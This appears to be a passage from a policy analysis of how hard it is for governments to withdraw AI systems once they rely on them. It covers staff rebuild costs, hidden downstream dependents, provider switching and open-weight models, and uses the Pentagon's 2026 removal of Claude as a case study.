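The result depends mostly on how long it takes to rebuild the staff. If rebuilding takes six months, the AI mandate stays revocable even after every caseworker has left. If it takes two years, roughly what new disability examiners need to become fully proficient, the mandate becomes irrevocable before the statutory program at either rate of turnover. Turnover changes the order only in the middle row, where the AI mandate becomes irrevocable first if more than about 10% of caseworkers leave each year. Allowing two years for the office to adopt the system and redesign its work would not change the order in any of these cases.

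The AI mandate's cost has a ceiling because an office cannot lose more than all of its caseworkers, while the statutory program's cost keeps rising. If the fault did 200 units of harm, an AI mandate with a one-year rebuild would never become irrevocable, but the statutory program would in year 20. The office can lower the ceiling by keeping some caseworkers in practice. With a one-year rebuild and 100 units of harm, keeping 167 of the original 500 would be enough to keep the mandate revocable indefinitely. With a two-year rebuild, the office would need 334.

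These figures for the AI mandate leave out H, the harm to downstream dependents. If the housing department, the charity and others like them would together lose 30 units, the 6.8 years in the table would fall to 3.9. If 15% of its caseworkers left each year, even the office that could rebuild in six months would then pass the point of no return after about 17 years.

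## Reliance by people and systems outside the mandate

A real benefits office would have to find the people and systems that rely on it before it could estimate their losses, and many of them may have no dealings with the office.

### How one score travels

Suppose the benefits office's urgency score runs from 0 to 100, and the city's housing department puts every household above 80 on its list for emergency housing. Other people then act on the list:

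- A contractor that runs temporary housing uses the length of the list to forecast how many hotel rooms to rent next month.
- A hotel owner sees steady bookings and borrows money to convert another floor.
- The electricity company gets a copy of the list and avoids disconnecting anyone on it.
- A family on the list turns down a flat far from the children's school because it expects a better offer within weeks.

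None of them has an agreement with the benefits office, and the hotel owner has never heard of the score. It reaches the hotel only as a number of rooms, with no sign that AI was involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. Developers increasingly use one AI system's output as input or training data for another, often with little disclosure. Because different inputs can produce the same output, it is hard to trace a result to its source.

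An office could quickly lose track of who relies on its AI system's score. Suppose three organizations use the score directly, each passes something based on it to three more, and each of those does the same, for a total of 39 dependents. If the office and every organization can each name 80% of those they supply, the office can trace 80% of the direct users, 64% of the next group and 51% of the last, or about 22 in all. If they can each name only half, the office can trace about seven. This example is only an illustration, because no published study appears to have followed a government AI system's output this far.

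An office that counted only the 22 of the 39 dependents it had found would put the harm at about 17 units instead of the 30 in the earlier illustration, assuming each dependent would lose the same amount. It would think it had five years to withdraw the system when it had 3.9.

Better records would help. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a way to document a model's ancestry, and describes a similar effort by the Linux Foundation, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the outside components in a system. These records mostly cover what a system is made from, while the benefits office needs to know who uses its system's output. The office could require direct users to register before they receive scores and to report anyone they pass the scores to, which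 would probably identify the electricity company but not the hotel owner.

Even a change of AI supplier could harm some of those who rely on the office's scores. If the new system scored 12% of claims above 80 instead of 8%, the housing list would grow by 400 more households each week, even though the scale would still run from 0 to 100.

### Separate mandates that share a model

Three cities might each hire a different contractor to process benefit claims, and all three contractors might use the same AI model on the same cloud service. Each city can revoke its own mandate, but if the model turns out to have a serious fault, all three have a reason to withdraw it at the same time. They will then compete for the same workers to replace it.

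Suppose each city is short of 350 caseworkers and the country can train 350 a year. A city that withdraws alone gets all the new recruits and builds up a backlog of 182,000 claims, as before. If all three withdraw together and share the recruits equally, each needs three years to fill its posts and accumulates 546,000 claims. The cities could avoid the larger backlogs by withdrawing one at a time, but only if the fault is mild enough for the others to keep using the model while they wait.

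The best evidence on how much organizations share is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). It maps relationships among about 9,700 organizations, starting from 36 major model developers and using automated searches of news articles, press releases and company blogs. Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% held 80% of the ties. The figure was 85% in the part of the network that concerns AI models.

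The map also contains supply chains that a customer might not know about. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft license. Chip and computing suppliers are furthest upstream. US federal agencies and the military are near the downstream end because they mostly buy AI, so they rely on many companies with which they have no contract.

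Cen and colleagues count publicly reported relationships, so their data omit private deals and don't measure revenue or computing power. They started from 36 large developers, which probably makes those developers look more central than they are. They find that concentration has risen since the end of 2023, but one of their measures, the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration, trended upward. That increase by itself suggests that choice was growing.

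Hopkins and colleagues argue that choice shrinks for a different reason. A customer builds its software around one model's quirks and starts using the other tools its provider sells with the model, so switching providers means rebuilding the software and retraining staff. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many customers it has happened to.

### What outages reveal

An outage is like an unplanned withdrawal of a system, so it gives some idea of who depends on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one that started late on October 19, 2025, in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database that many other Amazon services use.

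Engineers repaired the database in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because other services had failed in the meantime. AWS had no established recovery procedure for one of those failures. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call center service heard busy tones or silence. Goodin (2025) reported in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* that Ookla, a network intelligence company, received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organizations.

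Some of the dependencies were hidden. Customers worldwide could not use one common type of login to run queries in Redshift, an Amazon data analysis service, for about an hour and a half because the software was checking those logins in Virginia, which AWS called a defect. Amazon's customer support system switched to another region as planned but then blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. If Amazon could miss dependencies in services it built, a benefits office is unlikely to find all of its own.

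AI services have shared points of failure too. On April 20, 2026, an overloaded login component disrupted ChatGPT for an hour and 42 minutes, by OpenAI's account. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* (2026) reports that some people also could not log in to OpenAI's coding tool or its developer platform, which many businesses use.

Complaints about an outage come from people who know they use the service, but stock markets give some evidence of less visible reliance. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading during ChatGPT outages. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* similarly found that individual investors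 made 6.3% fewer trades during outages. These results show that people relied on ChatGPT, but not that they lost much when it failed, because waiting an hour to buy a share does little harm.

Italy's data protection authority caused a longer interruption when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that during the ban, financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate and the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened. Anyone who traded those shares paid for the wider gap, including people who had never used ChatGPT. This is perhaps the closest thing to a measurement of H, the harm to downstream dependents, although it covers only one market.

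The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence about AI. Microsoft's email and office software failed on November 11, and two days later a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency all had problems within the following week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

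AI contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage, according to the director of national intelligence, who attributed it to urgent repairs of flaws that AI had helped find in the programming language PHP. But the November failures mainly show how much people depend on ordinary computing. A benefits office that replaced its AI with older software would still depend on it.

All of these interruptions were also temporary, so users could wait for the service to return, and nobody had to hire or retrain anyone. Outages can therefore show who a withdrawal would affect, but they provide very little evidence about F, the cost of rebuilding the fallback.

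### Hidden reliance on statutory programs

AI mandates do not reach an unusual number of people compared with surveillance and spending programs. Section 702 has few direct users, mostly in intelligence agencies, while Social Security pays about 70 million people. A city's AI-run claims system falls between the two.

Reliance on the two statutory programs is easier to trace than reliance on an AI mandate. A pension agency has a list of its pensioners. Officials have estimated Section 702's share of the president's daily briefing, so someone must have recorded where the intelligence went.

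But statutory programs can have hidden dependents too. The US government created Social Security numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings. From 1946, the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. The tax authorities adopted the numbers in the early 1960s, banks and credit bureaus also came to rely on them, and the government dropped the notice from new cards in 1972. Nobody has a complete list of the databases that use the numbers. Congress could still end the pensions without much effect on those databases, because a number works as an identifier even after the program ends. An urgency score is different because the housing department needs a new one for every new claim.

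The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a closer match to an AI mandate. The US military runs it, Congress funds it every year, and phone networks, banks and farmers around the world constantly need its signal. No one could list everyone who would suffer if it stopped. So hidden reliance on a continuous output is not unique to AI, though it is unusual among surveillance and benefit programs.

AI may still produce this kind of reliance faster. GPS users need receivers, which took decades to become cheap and common, but a housing department can add an urgency score to its database in an afternoon. How often departments do this is unknown because governments do not collect the information.

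### Who would fight a withdrawal

Dependents who are hard to find are also hard to organize. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often prevail over much larger ones. A single company that stood to lose $1 million from a withdrawal could sensibly spend several hundred thousand dollars on lobbying. If 100,000 people stood to lose $10 each, most would do nothing, like the taxpayers who each pay $12 for the heating allowance, partly because they would benefit from other people's protests without joining in.

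Olson thought large groups usually organize only if members get something outsiders do not. AARP, for example, offers its members discounts and access to insurance. Pensioners also know exactly what they would lose, because they receive it every month.

The hotel owner and the families on the housing list have neither advantage. The company that supplies the AI would probably be the best-organized opponent of a withdrawal. Its lost revenue would add little to the revocation cost, because the government would save most of that money, but it would give the company a strong reason to lobby.

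Diffuse reliance can therefore make withdrawing an AI system more harmful while weakening the resistance to it. A minister might withdraw a system that had become irrevocable in the practical sense, and do more harm than good, because the people who needed it never spoke up. Ministers might also keep a bad system because its supplier lobbied well.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Scattered users do sometimes organize. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes, and within three days of the launch chief executive Sam Altman had said the company would bring GPT-4o back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the model returned for paying customers. VentureBeat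 reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest posts, found that some people had built their creative work around GPT-4o. Others were attached to its personality or objected to losing the choice.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models had some of the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT for free.

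The protests were larger this time, but OpenAI still withdrew GPT-4o. According to its help page, customers on business, enterprise and education plans could keep using the model in customized assistants until April 3, seven weeks longer than everyone else. Developers could still build on some versions of the model.

Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. This fits Olson's argument fairly well, because a small group with strong feelings did most of the campaigning. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. The sample would not include people who had quietly moved to another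 model.

In August, the protesters included many paying customers who had lost the model without warning. By February, most users had switched to newer models, and OpenAI could accept disappointing the rest. Six months was apparently enough for most people to adapt, though they only had to switch from one AI model to another.

The GPT-4o users could also see the model's name in a menu, so they knew what OpenAI had taken away and whom to blame. People who depend indirectly on a benefits office would lack that advantage. If the urgency score disappeared, the hotel owner would notice only that bookings had dropped.

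OpenAI says it learned more about how people used GPT-4o after removing it and then bringing it back. Software engineers sometimes deliberately switch a system off for a short time to see who complains, which they call a scream test. The benefits office could announce a one-day shutdown of its AI. In year five, about 2,000 claims would arrive that day and the remaining 150 caseworkers could settle 600, so 1,400 would wait until the system came back. The housing department would probably call within hours. The contractor that rents hotel rooms once a month might not notice, so the office would need a longer and more expensive test to find it.

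## Modular systems and competition among providers

Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT had moved to a newer model by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. Skeptics of irrevocability expect governments to switch AI systems about as easily. They see a benefits office's system as a component that takes in a claim and returns a score and a draft decision, so the office could replace it with any other system that does the same job.

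Their best point is that when a government considers dropping an AI supplier, every rival has an incentive to help, because the winner gets the contract. By contrast, anyone who wants to repeal a statutory program has to fight its beneficiaries, and few people profit if the repeal succeeds. Rival AI suppliers can offer free trials, tools that convert the old system's files, and engineers to do the work. The government can also replace one part at a time, for instance by changing the software that ranks claims and keeping the software that drafts decisions.

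### What makes a system replaceable

An office can easily replace its AI provider if it has a standard interface, good tests, portable data and a second supplier it has already approved.

A standard interface lets the office switch to a different model without rewriting its software. Many AI companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. On the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a new model, Willison (2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) tried it with a general-purpose command that needed little more than a web address, an access key and the model's name.

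The tests are past claims with known answers, which any substitute has to get right. Data is portable if the office can export its records, including caseworkers' corrections, in a form another system can read. The second supplier should have a contract and security clearance before the office needs to switch. The Pentagon's reliance on a single model for classified work illustrates the risk of having no alternative ready.

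### Moving the benefits office to a new supplier

Suppose the benefits office changes suppliers in year five. The durations below are invented, but they show which steps take the most time and how much of the work the office can do in advance.

| Task | Unprepared office | Prepared office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirect requests to the new model | Under a day | Under a day |
| Rewrite the prompts | 2 weeks | 1 week |
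| Reconnect databases and other tools | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Move stored records | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Test on past claims | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Obtain security approval | 26 weeks | Already done |
| Train staff and run a trial | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

These tasks take the unprepared office 50 weeks and the prepared office nine if done one after another. The old system can usually keep running in the meantime, so even the slow move delays few claims. But if an emergency forced the office to switch the old system off at once, 7,000 claims a week would go unsettled until the new one was ready. The backlog would reach 63,000 claims for the prepared office and 350,000 for the unprepared one, almost twice the backlog from returning the work to people over a year. An office in that position would probably cut corners on approval and testing.

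Changing the model itself is the quickest task. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the model is only one part of the service customers buy. The rest includes software that manages the model's requests, tools it can use, search systems that feed it current information, computing capacity, and guarantees about security and support.

Prompts, the written instructions a model receives, need revising because the office has tuned them to the old model. If the old model often overlooked handwritten notes, the office may have repeated the instruction to read them three times in the prompt, and a new model might then give the notes too much weight. Caseworkers have also learned which of the old system's drafts to distrust, and for a while they would check the new system's drafts for mistakes the old one made.

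Security approval can take the longest because the office does not control it. US agencies can generally use a cloud service only if it is authorized under a federal program called FedRAMP. Authorization has often taken a year or more, though the government has been trying to shorten the process.

Testing the new system also requires someone who knows the right answers. If the system makes no serious mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen claims, the office can be about 95% confident that the system's true rate of such mistakes is below 0.1%, or ten claims a week. But if the office takes its answers from past decisions that the old AI drafted, it is mostly testing whether the two systems agree, and a replacement with the same faults would pass. Settling the 3,000 claims from scratch would avoid this, but it would take all 150 remaining caseworkers a week. So even switching providers goes better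 if the office still has people who can do the work.

### How customers behave when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one interface. Its customers can switch models by editing a name, so their behavior gives some idea of why people stay with a model when switching is technically easy.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three major releases. Customers adopted each new model quickly, and its use leveled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of rival companies' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew just as fast without an obvious fall in use of any comparable model. Fradkin acknowledges that other events in the same weeks could have affected these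 patterns.

He also found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chat, each sent requests to a mix of models. This is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems, because each user of an app could be loyal to a single model.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses firm-level data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models still did more than 90% of their work with one, which looks more like experimentation than keeping a backup. The only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so many firms with two models probably still had one supplier.

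*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, with open models, which anyone can download and run. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, even though they cost about six times as much on average. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions.

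Some customers paid more for models that did worse on tests. The open model Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

Customers who pay six times as much for a model they could replace by changing the model name may be stuck with it, or they may think it is better. Nagle and Yue cannot tell which. Customers may have spent months fitting their prompts and software to one model, but the tests may also miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as reliability. Some customers may not know that a cheaper model has caught up.

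Fast adoption is also ambiguous evidence about how easily customers can switch providers. Customers who moved from one Claude model to the next may find it easy to switch to any model, or only to another from the same company. Fradkin noticed that Claude stayed popular although Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that when several companies run the same open model, a company with a 10% lower price gets about 11% more use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers therefore seem quite willing to change supplier if they can keep the model.

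OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to the cheaper host, which inflates the first estimate, and cheap models are often worse, which lowers the second. Still, the difference between them suggests that customers stay with a model because of its quality or the work they have built around it, and that their connection to the supplier matters much less.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and at one of its investors, also found that some early customers stay unusually long. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among later customers. They attribute this, perhaps correctly, to customers building their systems around the first model that solved their problem. Still, about 60% of this group were no longer using the model after five months, and few beneficiaries of a spending program leave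 it that fast by choice.

The 80% share did not last either. Aubakirova and colleagues put open models at about a third of tokens by late 2025. Taboga found that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of those closed models still nearly tripled over the same six months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold, and about five-sixths of the growth went to other models. Existing work may therefore have stayed where it was, while new work evidently goes to cheaper models.

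Some companies do move existing work to another provider when the savings are large. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

A benefits office would probably find it harder to switch providers than any of these customers did. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market. Its customers chose it partly because they wanted to be able to switch, and they rarely need a minister's approval to do so.

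### A model nobody can take away

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, remove one kind of dependence on the developer. Once the office has its own copy, the developer cannot retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or raise the price of using it.

These models are also good enough to be realistic substitutes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

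The true lags may be a little longer than these. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

For many governments, the American figure matters more than the Chinese one. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025. A bill before the US Congress would bar agencies from using AI from adversary countries, though it had not passed by August 2026. An agency that ruled out Chinese models would be about six months behind the best closed systems instead of three.

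That is probably tolerable for claims. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A caseworker who settles 20 claims a week spends about two hours on each. The estimate is a loose guide, because the underlying measure counts a task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time, and a benefits office needs a much higher success rate. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, and much of claims processing is repetitive.

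The office would still need computers to run the model and engineers to maintain it, or a company to provide both. Providers can run out of capacity when it is most needed. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. If a fault in a popular model sent many agencies to the same substitute at once, some would have to wait. Open weights reduce this risk because other companies can run the model too.

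### Using AI to leave AI

AI is also making software cheaper to replace. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved the program's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

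Both were rewrites of ordinary software, where engineers can run the old and new versions side by side to check that they behave the same way. Database connections and converted records can be checked similarly, so agents should be able to do much of that work for the benefits office. But rewriting prompts, reconnecting tools and moving records account for only ten of the unprepared office's 50 weeks, so the move would still take 40 weeks even if AI did those tasks instantly.

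Faster software development might help more with a function withdrawal. If agents could rebuild the office's discarded case-management software in one month instead of six, the office would avoid roughly 150,000 delayed claims before it hired anyone.

AI tutors might shorten the training as well. If they helped the office hire and train its 350 caseworkers in six months instead of a year, the backlog from hiring and training would halve to 91,000 claims. In the earlier comparison of an AI mandate with a statutory program, a six-month rebuild kept the mandate revocable indefinitely, not counting harm to downstream dependents. This is the skeptics' strongest reply on function withdrawal, but it depends on a speed-up that nobody seems to have demonstrated for caseworkers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who learned with AI remembered less. A government withdrawing AI because it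 no longer trusted any of it would also be reluctant to let AI train the replacements.

### Lock-in outside the model

As models become easier to swap, suppliers have more reason to use the rest of the system to keep customers from leaving. Taboga observes that American AI companies increasingly sell whole systems instead of bare models, and that the systems earn higher margins. Customers who leave can lose their history, the permissions and connections they set up for AI agents, and tests they tuned to one model's behavior.

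Over five years, the benefits office handles 2.6 million claims. If caseworkers corrected the AI's draft on 5% of them, the office would have 130,000 examples of the system's mistakes, which would be very useful for testing or training a replacement. The office could give these examples to any supplier if it kept them as ordinary records, but it would lose them when it changed suppliers if they existed only as adjustments to the old supplier's closed model. The Pentagon has a similar problem with the hundreds of thousands of agents its staff have built on GenAI.mil, since another company's platform might not run them.

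An office can avoid most of this lock-in by requiring the supplier, from the start, to hand over all corrections, prompts and logs in a common format every month, and by checking that another system can read them. This costs little at the start, when several companies want the contract, but may be expensive to negotiate in year five.

Contract terms don't help if the rival model has the same fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, much more often than if they had guessed independently. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

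Some models may also have learned from one another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such copying could pass on a model's mistakes along with its abilities. The accusation is contested, and Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using data of this kind to train Kimi K3. But an office that switched from Claude to Kimi because of a subtle bias in Claude's decisions would have good reason to test Kimi for the same bias.

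### When a backup supplier replaces the backup staff

A second AI supplier can make an office more willing to let its caseworkers go. One reason to keep people who can work without AI is that the AI might fail, and a standby contract with another supplier is much cheaper insurance than a few hundred salaries.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a serious fault forces the office to drop its current system. If a second supplier's system had the same risk and its faults were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1%, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the office no longer needed many caseworkers in reserve. But if half of each system's serious faults also affected the other, the chance would be about 5%, and a manager who had cut the reserve based on the 1% estimate would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five.

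Competition can still make a function withdrawal less disruptive. The backlog of 182,000 claims builds up because the minister switches the AI off before the new caseworkers arrive. If a rival's system filled the gap, the 150 remaining caseworkers would immediately take back 3,000 claims a week, and each recruit would take back another 20 a week. Over the year, the rival's system would handle the 182,000 claims that would otherwise have waited. Even if it misrouted 1% of them, 1,820 claims would be misrouted, compared with 182,000 delayed without it.

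This greatly reduces D, the disruption from withdrawal, provided a rival is ready and does not share the fault. Competition reduces the other revocation costs much less. A new supplier can spare the housing department and other downstream dependents most of their losses by producing scores that mean the same thing, but only while AI keeps doing the work. F, the cost of rebuilding the fallback, hardly changes, because the office still has to find, train and pay 350 caseworkers.

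The minister may also never finish the withdrawal. Once the rival's system is working well, K, the harm of keeping AI, is low again, and hiring 350 people looks like a waste of money. Each switch can be sensible even as the office becomes less able to work without AI. If 15% of caseworkers left each year and the office replaced none, it could change suppliers smoothly every two years and have only 189 of its original 500 caseworkers at the third switch.

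## What happened when governments withdrew automated systems

Who has the legal power to withdraw an automated system depends on how the government authorized it. If the system runs under a contract, one official can often end it. US federal contracts normally let the government terminate them for its own convenience, paying for the work already done and the reasonable costs of closing down, but not for the profit the supplier had hoped to make. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another. Regulations take longer to withdraw, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court would accept. Only the legislature can repeal a statute.

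An automated system is easier to withdraw when the law permits it than when the law requires it. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act permits the head of the welfare department to use computer programs to make decisions, so officials can stop using a program without asking parliament. If a law instead required the hypothetical benefits office to rank its claims with an AI system, the minister could not switch the system off until the legislature changed the law.

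Repealing that mandate would be difficult both politically and practically. Its supporters could block repeal at every veto point, and a successful repeal in year five would still leave the office with 150 caseworkers and a growing backlog. If changing the law took a year, a faulty system would keep doing harm during that time, but the office could use the year to hire. If all 350 new caseworkers were in place when the law changed, there would be no backlog. A minister who can end a mandate immediately may well do so before anyone is ready to take over the work.

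### Claude on classified networks

The best public record of a government removing a modern AI system comes from the Pentagon, which stopped using Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude had been the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the military's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic supplied it together with Amazon's cloud business and the data analysis company Palantir. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates Claude's security clearance to late 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

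The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide how the military uses the model. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. Pentagon officials replied that law and policy already covered both subjects, and that a private company should not restrict the military's lawful use of a critical tool. Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, although OpenAI's Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines.

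Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published in mid-February, reported that an official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

On February 27, after the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had typically reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed on March 3. The military had 180 days, until about the end of August, to remove Claude.

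Replacements were available almost at once. The Pentagon had approved xAI for classified work that same week, and OpenAI signed a deal to supply classified networks within hours of the February announcement. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that OpenAI later had to amend its agreements after seeking protections similar to Anthropic's.

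The defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single AI supplier. The Pentagon's classified networks had depended on one supplier, which Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later called a mistake regardless of the dispute.

### Seven months of removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. Changing the software around the model took longer. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows in the military's Maven targeting platform, and had to rebuild parts of the software.

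Many users did not want to switch from Claude, according to Reuters interviews with Pentagon staff and contractors published in Air Force Times. Some were delaying the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude, and developers were frustrated at losing agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

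A weakness of revoking a mandate by order is that another official can cancel the order as easily as it was issued, which gives people who dislike it a reason to wait. Most staff seem to have complied anyway. One official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this".

The Pentagon's switch was expected to be slow. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. On March 17, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran.

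Some parts of the military moved away from Claude sooner than others. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

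On September 10, after the deadline had passed, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took 216 days from the formal designation, about five weeks longer than planned.

Accounts conflict on whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". According to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. They said Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped identify possible targets, which is the kind of work Maven does. A Korean summary,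 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), also places Claude in Maven and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it.

Most of Maven may have moved off Claude while a few older workflows still relied on it, or the sources may have meant another system. Michael had an interest in presenting the removal as nearly complete, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the public evidence does not settle the question.

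### What the switch cost

The military took seven months to change suppliers, during a war and with many of its own users opposed. That is roughly half the time Saunders expected, and well short of the 50 weeks in the hypothetical timetable for an unprepared benefits office. It is still slow compared with software developers on a marketplace, who can change suppliers by editing a model's name.

The Pentagon also had some advantages. Senior officials wanted the change badly enough to accept disruption, and several large companies wanted the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would support a smooth transition. Claude's role was also fairly limited. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an autonomous agent, and said it was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

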